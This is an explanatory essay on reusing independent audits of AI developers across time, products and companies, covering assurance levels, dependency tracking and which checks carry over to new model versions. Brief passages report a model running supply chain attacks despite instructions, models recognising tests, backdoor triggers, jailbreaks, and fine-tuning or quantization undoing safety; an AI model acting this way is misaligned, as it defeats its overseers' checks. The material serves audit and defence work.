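# Certifying an AI developer's audit once and reusing it across products and companies

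## What an audit of an AI developer covers and what it means to reuse one

An audit of an AI developer is an independent check of whether the company, its models or its products meet stated requirements, or whether claims made about them are true. An auditor might check that the company tested a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, or that only a handful of employees can copy the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model). An audit usually takes weeks or longer, and the models keep changing in the meantime, which is why people are interested in reusing audits. Reusing an audit means that an auditor does the work once and other people rely on the result for a later model, a related product or perhaps even a second company that buys from the same supplier.

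Financial auditors and aviation certifiers have decades of practice in independent examination, but AI auditors have very little. In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged that auditing in their full sense did not exist yet, although they count a few recent reviews as early examples of its lowest level. (The lead author used to work on policy at OpenAI.) So claims about how AI audits would work are mostly proposals, and most experience with reusing audits comes from other sectors.

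### What there is to examine, and who does what

It helps to have a company to point at. Larkfield is a fictional developer that trains one large base model and makes two model versions from it. A model version is one fixed set of weights, so any further training, however slight, makes a new version. Assistant is the general-purpose version, and Coder has had extra training on programming. Larkfield sells three products:

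- a chatbot, which runs Assistant behind a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and filters that block dangerous requests;
- an API, a connection through which other companies' software can query Assistant with lighter filters and with prompts and tools of their own;
- a coding agent, which runs Coder and can edit files and execute commands on a customer's machines.

Larkfield rents its computers from Skerry, a cloud company that also hosts Penhale, a rival developer.

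An auditor could examine any of five kinds of object. The broadest is the organisation, including who at Larkfield can stop a release and how the company handles incidents. The second is its pipeline, which consists of the data, code, infrastructure, people and procedures that produce, test and release the models. The third is a model version. The fourth is a system, which combines a model version with its prompts, tools, safeguards and surrounding software, so the chatbot and the API are different systems even though both run Assistant. The fifth is a use, which is what somebody does with a system, such as a hospital group letting the chatbot draft letters to patients. If an auditor finds that the chatbot reliably refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, that finding applies only to the chatbot. It doesn't establish whether Assistant also refuses when an API customer uses it without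 the chatbot's filters.

The auditor collects the evidence and reaches a conclusion. A certifier, which may be the same body as the auditor, issues the certificate. This is a formal statement, limited in scope and time, that an audit found the requirements met. An accreditor formally recognises that an auditor or certifier is competent to do the work. Accreditation therefore implies nothing about Larkfield's models. For auditors of frontier AI, accreditation is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme with tiers and specialist endorsements. The relying party is any person or organisation that uses an audit it did not carry out, such as the hospital group, an insurer or a regulator.

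People often say "audit" when they mean "evaluation". An evaluation measures something, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks that Coder can solve. An audit checks whether a claim is true or a requirement has been met. If Larkfield's policy requires extra safeguards before the release of any model that solves more than 30 per cent of those tasks, an auditor would use the evaluation as one piece of evidence, re-run part of it, and check the release records to see whether the company followed the policy. Most outside work on frontier models so far has been evaluation, and few outsiders have looked at how the companies govern themselves.

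### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third-party work in which the auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The standards matter because a company could otherwise pass by making only weak claims, such as that it gave safety some thought before a launch. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence.

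"Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. The proposal covers companies that train or greatly extend such models, mainly models whose weights stay private. It does not cover a bank that only builds a complaints tool on Larkfield's API. But according to the proposal, an audit of the bank's tool would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model. Reuse is therefore part of the scheme from the start, since nobody expects the bank's auditor to redo the work on Larkfield.

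The authors want auditors to take the whole company as the unit of analysis. Their reason is what they call an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company's risk. Larkfield offers plenty of chances for one. The chatbot might be in excellent order while an internal research model with wider permissions goes unexamined. An engineer might loosen a filter the week after the audit, with the weights untouched. Assistant might be harmless in a chat window and dangerous once a customer chains many calls together with tools. Or the API might have superb defences in front of a badly guarded store of weights, in which case a thief gets the model without any filters at all. The proposed remedy is to examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. (Hardware belongs there partly because records of computer use can reveal a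 training run that nobody mentioned.)

The argument that a finding about a part cannot stand for the whole is persuasive, but it also complicates reuse. By the same reasoning, a finding about the whole does not automatically apply to each part, so good governance at Larkfield does not prove that the coding agent behaves well.

Audits vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They acknowledge that their cost figures are rough guesses.

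| Level | What the auditor examines | What can still slip through | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months, through an API, with some internal documents; most company statements taken on trust | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots complete | $300,000–600,000 |
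| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, for months: unredacted safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews, a re-run sample of internal tests | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | In principle every company activity, over several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
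| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, by several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and checks on hardware | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends that all frontier AI meet at least AAL-1 and that the most advanced developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. This is slightly awkward for reuse, because AAL-1 was the first level to be ready but its conclusions go out of date fastest. The paper describes them as having "a short half-life", and they reveal little about the company beyond the one system. At AAL-3, the auditor watches for changes continuously, and a certificate automatically loses its standing when something important changes.

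Access has improved since January, at least at one company. METR is a US nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given a METR team equipment and workspace in its offices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the team's tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot block METR's publications, though it can have certain categories of information removed. METR is the only organization in the top tier of three. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The top tier is much closer to the standing presence of AAL-3 than to three weeks of API access, although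 access alone does not make an audit. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, said in the EconoTimes piece that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests are especially important for reuse, because a later auditor can run them again and compare the results.

A relying party may not see all the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question about the developer rather than any one model. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published descriptions of what was missing, but a reader who cannot see the facts behind a conclusion will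 have trouble telling when one of those facts has changed.

### Why reuse is tempting

There are few AI auditors. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom said there were a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 people and that Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI systems, had 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute was the largest in the field, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

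Money does not quickly fix the shortage of qualified people. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that few people have both the technical and governance skills, and that AI companies often hire them away. The institute, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. It works on standards for audits but does not perform them.

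Evaluators also get little time with the models. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its public release, but SecureBio got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

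Suppose Larkfield updates each of its three products every two months and wants a new AAL-1 audit each time. It would need 18 audits a year. At three weeks each, they would take one team 54 weeks, and at the estimated prices they would cost between $5.4 million and $10.8 million. Suppose also that 200 corporate customers each send Larkfield a security questionnaire. Its staff would answer much the same questions 200 times without producing any independent evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits to cut the cost of such checks, especially for buyers with little AI expertise.

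*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) illustrates the trade-off in reusing old results, though in software rather than company audits. It reports a replay of 714 public machine-learning pipelines under a rule that reused a step's old result as long as its declared inputs had not changed. The rule avoided 83.4 per cent of the step runs, but in 3.3 per cent of commits (saved changes to a project) it produced stale reuse, which means relying on an old result after something it depends on has changed. Neither figure transfers directly to audits, because a pipeline step is far simpler than a judgement about how a company handles incidents.

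### Four kinds of reuse

Suppose an auditor examined Larkfield, an AI developer, in March, looking mainly at its chatbot and how the chatbot is hosted, and found that the company met the requirements. By September, four parties want to use the audit report.

The hospital group already runs the chatbot and wants to know whether the finding still holds, which is a case of reuse over time. The group needs reason to believe that nothing the finding depends on has changed since March, or that any changes do not matter. A new set of weights could invalidate the finding, and so could the departure of the two people who ran incident response.

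A software firm is thinking of buying the coding agent. If it relied on the March audit, it would be reusing the audit across one developer's products. Even if the report were only a day old, the firm would have to work out which checks covered things the two products share. If the weights of Assistant and Coder sit in the same store under the same access rules, the March check on that store applies to both. The chatbot's refusal tests are of little use to the firm, because Coder has different weights and can execute commands.

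A different relying party, such as an insurer interested in the chatbot itself, can reuse an audit. The product and the date may be the same, and only the question differs. The auditor may have asked whether Larkfield had followed its own release policy, while the insurer wants to know how likely a large claim is. The insurer needs the audit's scope, requirements and assurance level to fit its purpose, and it needs the right to rely on a report written for someone else.

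Penhale, the rival, wants to use only the pages on Skerry's data centres, which is reuse across developers that share a supplier. Penhale needs evidence that Skerry runs the same controls for both customers. It also has to check its own setup, because Skerry may offer strong protection for stored weights that Larkfield switched on and Penhale never did.

### When an old audit is as good as a new one

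All four parties face the same question: what must be true for a relying party to be as justified by an old audit as by a new one? A little notation makes it more exact. Let *e* be the chance that a favourable finding was wrong about the thing the auditor examined, on the day of the audit. Let *d* be the chance that a correct finding nevertheless fails for the case the relying party cares about, whether because of a later date, a different product, a different question or a different developer. The chance of going wrong by trusting the old audit is then

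*e* + (1 − *e*)*d*

(This ignores the chance that a wrong finding has since become right.) A new audit of the case itself has only its own chance of error, *n*. The old audit is at least as good as the new one when *e* + (1 − *e*)*d* is no greater than *n*.

If the new audit would use the same methods at the same depth, *n* equals *e*, and the condition holds only when *d* is zero. But in practice, the alternative to an old audit is often a hurried new one. In an invented example, a months-long audit with *e* at 5 per cent and *d* at 4 per cent leaves a total risk of 8.8 per cent. If four days of testing would leave *n* at 15 per cent, the old audit is the better evidence. If *d* were 20 per cent instead, the old audit's risk would be 24 per cent, and the hurried test would be better.

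So the reliability of a reused finding depends almost entirely on *d*, which is also harder to know than *e*. An auditor can describe the access, methods and assurance level that affect *e*, but *d* depends on changes and differences that the auditor may never have seen. To keep *d* small, somebody has to know the finding's dependencies, meaning anything whose change could change the result of a check, and notice when one of them is different.

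## When an old result can stand in for a new check

Programmers have had a smaller version of this problem for decades. They need to know that a program still works after each change, but rerunning every old test can take a long time. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) describes a way to run only the tests that a change could affect. The algorithm maps the possible routes through the old and new programs, compares the maps step by step, and selects every test that had reached a point where they differ. One example is a program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file with a negative number (which should produce an error) and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer adds a line only to the code that handles the error, only the test with the negative number needs to be run again.

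Rothermel and Harrold proved that their method never skips an old test that could expose a new fault, assuming that everything else that might affect the program stays the same and that the old tests still describe what the program is supposed to do. Engineers also have to decide how finely to track dependencies. According to *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024), tracking them file by file is a good compromise, because finer tracking avoids more needless tests but takes more analysis and engineering.

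*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, an October 2026 preprint by the independent researchers Atanu Mukhopadhyay and Shravya Reddy Nalla, applies the idea to the checks a company runs before an AI release. These are mostly automated checks, such as fairness tests and security scans, so they cover only part of what an auditor would do at Larkfield.

### Six conditions for a valid record

Suppose Larkfield wants to release an update to its chatbot. It has already run many of the required checks on the previous release and kept an evidence record of each. An evidence record is the stored result of one check, with a digest that ties it to exactly what the check examined. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing even one character of the file changes the digest.

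Under the rules that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla propose, an old record is valid for the new release if it meets six conditions:

1. Somebody whom the company's policy authorises to perform that check signed the record, and the signature is genuine.
2. The policy still has the same terms for the check, namely its list of dependencies, its authorised signers and the maximum age of its results.
3. The context is the same, including the intended use, the setting and the risk tier.
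4. Every dependency on the list has the same digest as before.
5. The record has not passed its maximum age.
6. The result was a pass.

The second condition concerns only the check's own terms. If Larkfield tightens the rules for its security scan, it has to repeat the scan but can keep its fairness result.

The company must prepare a release under the current policy and have a valid record for every check that the policy makes mandatory at the release's risk tier. Larkfield could try to shorten the list of mandatory checks by declaring the chatbot low-risk, so the risk classification is also a mandatory check, with a record tied to the product's context.

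### The planner and the gate

Two separate programs apply these rules. One of them, the planner, chooses which checks to run. It selects any mandatory check that has a changed dependency or lacks a valid record, plus any that an event such as an incident has triggered. If something has changed that no check lists as a dependency, the planner runs all the mandatory checks.

The gate decides whether the release can go ahead. It works out the mandatory checks from the policy and tests every record against the six conditions, without relying on the planner's choices. A faulty planner can therefore waste computing time or delay a release, but it can't get a release through with a mandatory record missing. Verifying nine records on a laptop almost always took less than half a millisecond, so speed is not an obstacle.

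### What has to be true for reuse to match a full re-run

The paper proves that reusing valid records leads to the same release decision as running every check again, if four premises hold. The paper calls this decision equivalence.

To reuse an old result, the company must be able to tell whether each listed dependency has changed. This is easy for a file on its own computers. It is harder if Larkfield uses another company's model to grade the chatbot's answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may replace a model without changing its name. A habit, such as how carefully the incident team reads its alerts, has no digest to compare. The policy can allow a looser comparison, for example by ignoring changes to a file's layout, but then the comparison rule also needs review.

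The checks must also be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same decision. If they aren't, as is often the case with language models, the proposition still allows reuse as long as the old and new evaluations apply the same statistical rule.

The gate also has to enforce the rules in full. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared their gate with two weaker designs that resemble common practice. They tried nine manipulations or faults that a gate should stop, such as a team that edits a failed privacy result into a pass, or a model team that signs its own robustness test. A gate that relied on the planner stopped one of the nine. A gate that checked for signed passes under the current policy, but not who had signed them or which versions they described, stopped three. The full gate stopped eight. It also let through two legitimate releases and blocked one release that had honestly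 failed a check. Since they designed both the gate and the scenarios, the results test the gate's logic but give little evidence of how it would fare against a determined cheat.

The one case that got past all three gates violated the remaining premise, that the list of dependencies is complete. In that scenario, somebody changed the definition of the groups that a fairness test compares, but the test's list of dependencies did not include that definition.

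Suppose Larkfield has the chatbot draft 1,000 letters to patients, and its policy allows a gap of at most five percentage points between the error rates for older and younger people. The test's listed dependencies are the weights, the system prompt, the test cases and the script that calculates the gap. The script reads the definition of "older" from a separate file that nobody has listed.

In March, "older" means 65 and over. Of the 400 letters to older patients, 24 contain mistakes (6 per cent), compared with 24 of the 600 letters to everyone else (4 per cent). The gap is two points, so the chatbot passes. In June, a colleague changes the definition to 80 and over. Of the 100 letters to patients that age, 12 contain mistakes (12 per cent), compared with 36 of the other 900 (4 per cent). A new run would show a gap of eight points and the chatbot would fail, even though the letters are the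 same. But the March record still meets all six conditions. The signature is genuine, the listed files are unchanged and the result was a pass, so the gate lets the release through.

Even when all four premises hold, an old result is only as reliable as the original check. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, proved a similar result for code review, where a later change can bring back a fault that a programmer has fixed. In 6,420 comparisons on artificial program histories, selective re-checking always agreed with full re-checking and needed 34 per cent fewer test runs. But in one set-up, both methods counted about 11 per cent of the faults still present as fixed, because the tests were too weak to detect them.

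*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case at Anthropic. In April 2026, the company added an instruction to its coding agent's system prompt to make answers shorter. Several weeks of testing beforehand had found no decline in quality. When Anthropic later investigated complaints with a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 per cent drop. The changed prompt had passed new checks, so a perfect gate would have approved it. In the notation used earlier, decision equivalence can reduce *d* to zero as far as the check can measure it, but it does not change *e*.

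### How often the lists are incomplete

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's replay of 714 public pipelines gives an idea of how often hidden dependencies matter in practice. All the projects used Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides a pipeline into stages and uses their declared dependencies to decide which to re-run. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla treated each stage as a check and its output as the evidence. For each of 38,083 commits, they worked out which stages DVC would have re-run. They then analysed the code to find files that stages used but did not declare.

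In 71 per cent of commits, DVC's rule re-ran nothing. Stale reuse occurred in 3.3 per cent of commits, all of them in 31 per cent of the projects. Incomplete dependency lists were much more common than stale results. In the latest versions, 54 per cent of the stages that ran Python code had at least one undeclared code dependency. Most of these gaps rarely caused harm, because the undeclared file seldom changed unless a declared one changed too. When run on the same histories, the study's gate approved all 1,237 commits already found to have stale reuse.

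Not every stale result is wrong. A manual check of 40 randomly chosen cases confirmed a real undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of those, the change had plausibly altered the output, for example by rewriting the system prompt of an AI agent under test. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as a new function that the stage never used. The sample suggests that about 1.2 per cent of commits in the whole collection reused a result that a new run would plausibly have changed.

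Stale results were most common in evaluation stages, where they made up 4.9 per cent of the results that DVC reused, compared with 2.8 per cent in training and 2.0 per cent in data preparation. This is bad news for auditors, because evaluation results are the ones they are most likely to rely on.

One of the projects belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses predictive models to help set the assessed value of every residential property in the county. Until August 2024, the pipeline for one of these models listed each stage's data and settings but not the script that the stage ran. In January 2024, a programmer corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 when it should have made 1 the minimum. The line affected statistics on whether the office assessed homes uniformly and whether it treated cheap and expensive homes alike. Because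 the script was not listed, DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction.

The authors found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before the office added the scripts to its lists, and in none of the 141 afterwards. The zero is not very surprising, because the authors were looking for the kind of gap that the office closed. It is more telling that the office's programmers found the gap and chose the same remedy as the authors.

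A program can largely automate that remedy by following a script's imports (the other code files it loads) and adding them all to the list. The paper compares this rule with several others. Here, the "environment" means the files that specify which software packages a pipeline uses.

| Rule for re-running stages | Stage runs avoided | Commits with stale reuse from code or settings | Same, also counting environment changes |
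|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared dependencies only | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared dependencies and imports | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus the environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Declared dependencies, but re-run everything after an unlisted change | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imports removed most of the stale reuse with very little extra work. The cautious rule in the last row did no better and gave up almost half the savings. I expect an auditor would prefer the rule that includes the environment, because a new package version can easily change a test result, and the rule still avoids nearly three-quarters of the work.

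These figures are for small public projects, many of them coursework or hobbies, and most commits are not releases. A frontier developer might keep better lists of its dependencies, or it might have far more of them to track. The code analysis also missed some kinds of dependency, such as data stored outside the project, so the true rate of stale reuse in these projects may be higher.

The study also re-ran stages to try to confirm its findings, but only three of the 40 cases attempted produced a usable comparison, and the output had changed in one of them. Most of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code. Four ran but gave two different outputs from the same starting point, so even among these small projects, more cases violated the determinism premise than produced a usable comparison.

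### Repeating a sample of the reused checks

If nobody can be sure that a list is complete, the company can repeat some of the reused checks anyway. Auditors call this re-performance. Suppose that Larkfield repeats a randomly chosen fraction *ρ* of its reused checks at every release, and that a hidden dependency has made one old result wrong. The chance of missing the problem at one release is 1 − *ρ*. If the choices are independent, the chance of missing it at *n* releases in a row is

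(1 − *ρ*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *ρ* at 10 per cent and *n* at 20, this comes to 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. Larkfield would probably find the problem eventually, but it might make many releases relying on a bad result first.

The formula also assumes that a repeated check always reveals the problem. In the hand-examined sample, only 35 per cent of the changes had plausibly altered the output. If each repeat had a 35 per cent chance of giving a visibly different result, the hidden dependency would go undetected for 20 releases about 49 per cent of the time. In some of those cases the old result would still be right. But the dependency would still be missing from the list, and a later change that did matter could go unnoticed.

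Fixing each gap as it comes to light helps little. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated this policy on their 714 projects. With 10 per cent of reused stages repeated, adding each newly found dependency to the list reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by only 22 per cent, even assuming that every repeat revealed the problem. The repairs never caught up because new files kept bringing new hidden dependencies. Treating the first discovery as a sign that the whole list was unreliable, and adding all imports from then on, reduced the number by 55 per cent. Including imports from the start reduced it by 87 per cent.

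If an auditor repeats ten of Larkfield's old checks and one gives a different answer, the auditor should correct that result, find out how Larkfield makes its lists, and doubt the other results that rely on them.

### What belongs on the list for a large model

A complete list for the chatbot's refusal tests would include the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the test questions and the grading method. It also has to include the inference engine, the software that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran several open models on five engines and a reference implementation, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same and turning off the random choice of words. One small reasoning model scored between 62 and 78 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, depending only on the engine. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed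 to defeat a model's safeguards) varied by 8.9 percentage points.

A difference that large could easily turn a pass into a fail. But some of it came from default settings that users can correct, and a larger model's mathematics scores differed by less than a tenth of a point. Repeated runs of the small model on the same engine gave the same mathematics score every time. Much of the apparent unpredictability therefore comes from an unlisted dependency, which Larkfield can fix by listing the engine and its settings.

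The list of things a safety test depends on soon becomes very detailed, though. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, within a single engine, switching the routine for one core calculation changed the generated text on 39 to 55 per cent of prompts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug in the software that prepared its models for one type of chip. The bug sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word. Whether it did so could depend on which calculations had run just before, or on whether debugging tools were turned on, which is very unlikely to appear on anyone's list.

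Some things a result depends on cannot be held fixed in normal service. A server usually handles requests from several customers in one batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. This slightly changes the rounding, which can be enough to make the model choose a different word. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the chatbot at that moment. Reusing stored work from earlier prompts can have a similar effect. In the experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), requests sent one at a time gave identical answers with this storage turned off, but the answers could change when stored work was reused.

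Engineers can make a model's output exactly repeatable by using special calculation routines. But if Larkfield tested the chatbot with these routines and served customers with faster, ordinary ones, the evidence record would describe a system that no customer uses.

In ordinary software, a program can often establish that a test never used the part that changed. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large neural network, where a little extra training on one subject may change the answers on another. The safe choice is to treat the weights as a single dependency, so that any new model version invalidates every earlier test of behaviour. Other checks, such as those on building access, may carry over.

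### Replacing the same answer with the same odds

A language model's answers can vary, so a sensible test is statistical. Suppose Larkfield's policy requires the chatbot to comply with fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous requests. The tester sends 1,000 such requests, and the chatbot passes if it complies with no more than five. If the requests are independent and the true compliance rate is 0.2 per cent, the chatbot passes about 98 per cent of the time. At a true rate of 0.5 per cent, which is still within the policy, it passes only about 62 per cent of the time. At exactly 1 per cent, which breaches the policy, it still passes about 7 per cent of the time.

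An old pass no longer guarantees that a new run would also pass. Under the weaker premise, the old run had the same chance of passing as a new one would, provided that nothing relevant has changed. That is a reasonable basis for reuse, but reusing a result isn't quite equivalent to running the test again each time. If the chatbot passed in March by luck, reuse preserves the lucky result, whereas another test would probably expose it. But repeated tests also produce false alarms. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.2 per cent would fail at least one of six separate tests about 10 per cent of the time.

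Larkfield can store the counts as well as the pass. If the set-up is unchanged, the next tester can then add 1,000 new requests to the old 1,000 and get a more precise estimate, but the decision rule has to allow for the larger sample. Larkfield must also keep records of its failed runs. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 per cent has about a 29 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and that one pass would meet the six conditions even if four failures had come before it.

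The counts also show how close the result was to the limit, which matters when conditions vary a little. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that random variation in a model's calculations had almost no effect on words whose probability was close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An audit result is therefore a better candidate for reuse if the chatbot refused nearly every dangerous request with near-certainty than if many of its refusals were uncertain and it only just passed.

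## Which checks carry over between models and which must be repeated

Suppose Larkfield trains a successor to Assistant and switches the chatbot to it. If the weights count as a single dependency, every earlier test of the chatbot's behaviour lapses at the switch. But the auditor also checked who could stop a release, who could copy the weights and where the training data came from, and new weights don't obviously change any of that.

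### Layers that age at different speeds

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal for dividing the work into governance audits of the company that develops a model, audits of the model before release, and application audits of products built on it. Auditors at each layer would use findings from the others, so a product's auditor would not have to examine the whole company again.

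*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division and rates how quickly each kind of finding goes out of date. (An internal audit function is a team or hired firm that checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board.) Findings about a model's behaviour and capabilities go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and developers keep changing the models. Findings about the security and monitoring around the models last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest.

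These ratings are judgements, but they fit the pace of the industry. The paper cites an estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly model audit would fall about three releases behind. The authors think a yearly audit suits governance and the more stable security controls. But governance can also change within a year. Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and growth like that creates new teams that may not follow the procedures an auditor saw.

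The findings that stay valid longest also reveal the least about any particular model. Gomez and colleagues give an example from outside AI, the 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. The company had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers used known vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched. An auditor who had read only the policies could have assessed them correctly and still missed those vulnerabilities.

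### Nine kinds of check

The table below is an original synthesis of these layers and dependency tracking. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tried it on a developer. The last column assumes that the same developer releases a new model version before the original certificate expires.

| Check | What the result depends on | What breaks the transfer | For a new model version |
|---|---|---|---|
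| Governance | People, decision rights, policies and whether staff follow them | Reorganisation, departures, rapid growth, a release outside the usual process | Reuse |
| Security and access control | Storage, networks, accounts, access rules | A new data centre, a copy of the weights elsewhere, a model more worth stealing | Confirm by a short check |
| Data provenance | The source of each dataset, its filters and its records | New data or a changed filter | Reuse for unchanged datasets; redo for the rest |
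| Training code | Code, settings, software packages, the rules for rewarding the model | A change to any of these, or a new stage of training | Confirm by a short check; redo the changed parts |
| Evaluation method | Test questions, grading, computing budget, the testers' skill | Leaked questions, a model that solves everything or recognises the test | Confirm by a short check |
| Dangerous capabilities | Weights, tools, computing budget, effort put into prompting | New weights, better tools, a bigger budget | Redo |
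| Behavioural tendencies | Weights, prompts, tools, the situation, whether the model suspects a test | Almost any change | Redo |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitors, the model behind them, known methods of attack | A different model or filter, or a new attack | Redo, starting with the old attacks |
| Fit for a particular use | The whole system, its users, the task, the cost of mistakes | A different use, or a changed system for the same use | Redo for each use |

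A short check covers the dependencies without repeating the whole examination. For access control, the auditor would find out where Larkfield keeps the new weights and compare the list of people who can reach them with the March list. If a research cluster with looser rules also held a copy, the March finding would not cover that copy.

Sometimes an audit finding is still true when a new model arrives, but the auditor's judgement of it needs to be revisited. Suppose the auditor found in March that 12 employees could copy the weights, and considered that acceptable. The number may still be 12 in September, but that may be too many if the new model is much better at hacking and therefore more tempting to steal. The measures that keep a model contained during tests may also need to be judged again, even if they haven't changed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply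 chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. It therefore makes sense to run the capability tests first, because the results affect how much of the security audit is still good enough.

### Reusing facts about how a model was made

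*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), proposes a related division for security analysis. Companies would keep a library of known attacks that lists what an attacker would have to read or change for each attack to succeed. The library does not depend on any product, so a company can reuse it across products. For each product, the company must work out afresh what an attacker could actually reach and compare that with the requirements listed in the library.

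Many companies build on a model that somebody else trained, and they can't inspect the training. The paper tells them to write down what they assume about the training and why. A record of where the data came from would be a good reason. The paper also accepts the producer's reputation, which is much weaker evidence.

The paper's main example is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. The attacker must both add material to the training data and get the trigger into what the finished model reads. The target in this example is a filter for offensive advertisements, so an attacker who has poisoned the filter's training data but cannot buy advertising space fails.

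The same reasoning applies to Larkfield. Assistant and Coder come from one base model, so they share its training data. If an auditor finds that outsiders could have slipped text into that data, the finding applies to both products. But if only hospital staff type into the chatbot, an attacker has few ways to supply the trigger. The coding agent reads files written by strangers and can execute commands, so the same weakness could be serious there. The auditor can reuse the finding about the data, but has to work out the consequences for each product.

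### Small changes to the weights

Coder differs from Assistant only by some extra training on programming, which engineers call fine-tuning. Such training can also change how a model behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not tell the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

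In the control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said it was for a security class. The model trained on this data did not turn hostile. An auditor who knew only that the developer had added 6,000 samples of insecure code could not have told which of the two models was safe.

A change to a model can also undo an earlier safety measure without any further training. Quantization means storing each weight less precisely, so that the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantized models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. With unlearning methods that also tried to preserve general usefulness, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before quantization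 and 83 per cent after quantization to four bits per weight. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values as the original weights would have.

An auditor who tested only the full-precision model would have approved a removal that quantization reversed in the customers' copy. Quantization produces a different set of weights, so the quantized model should count as a new version, even though engineers may think of quantization as packaging.

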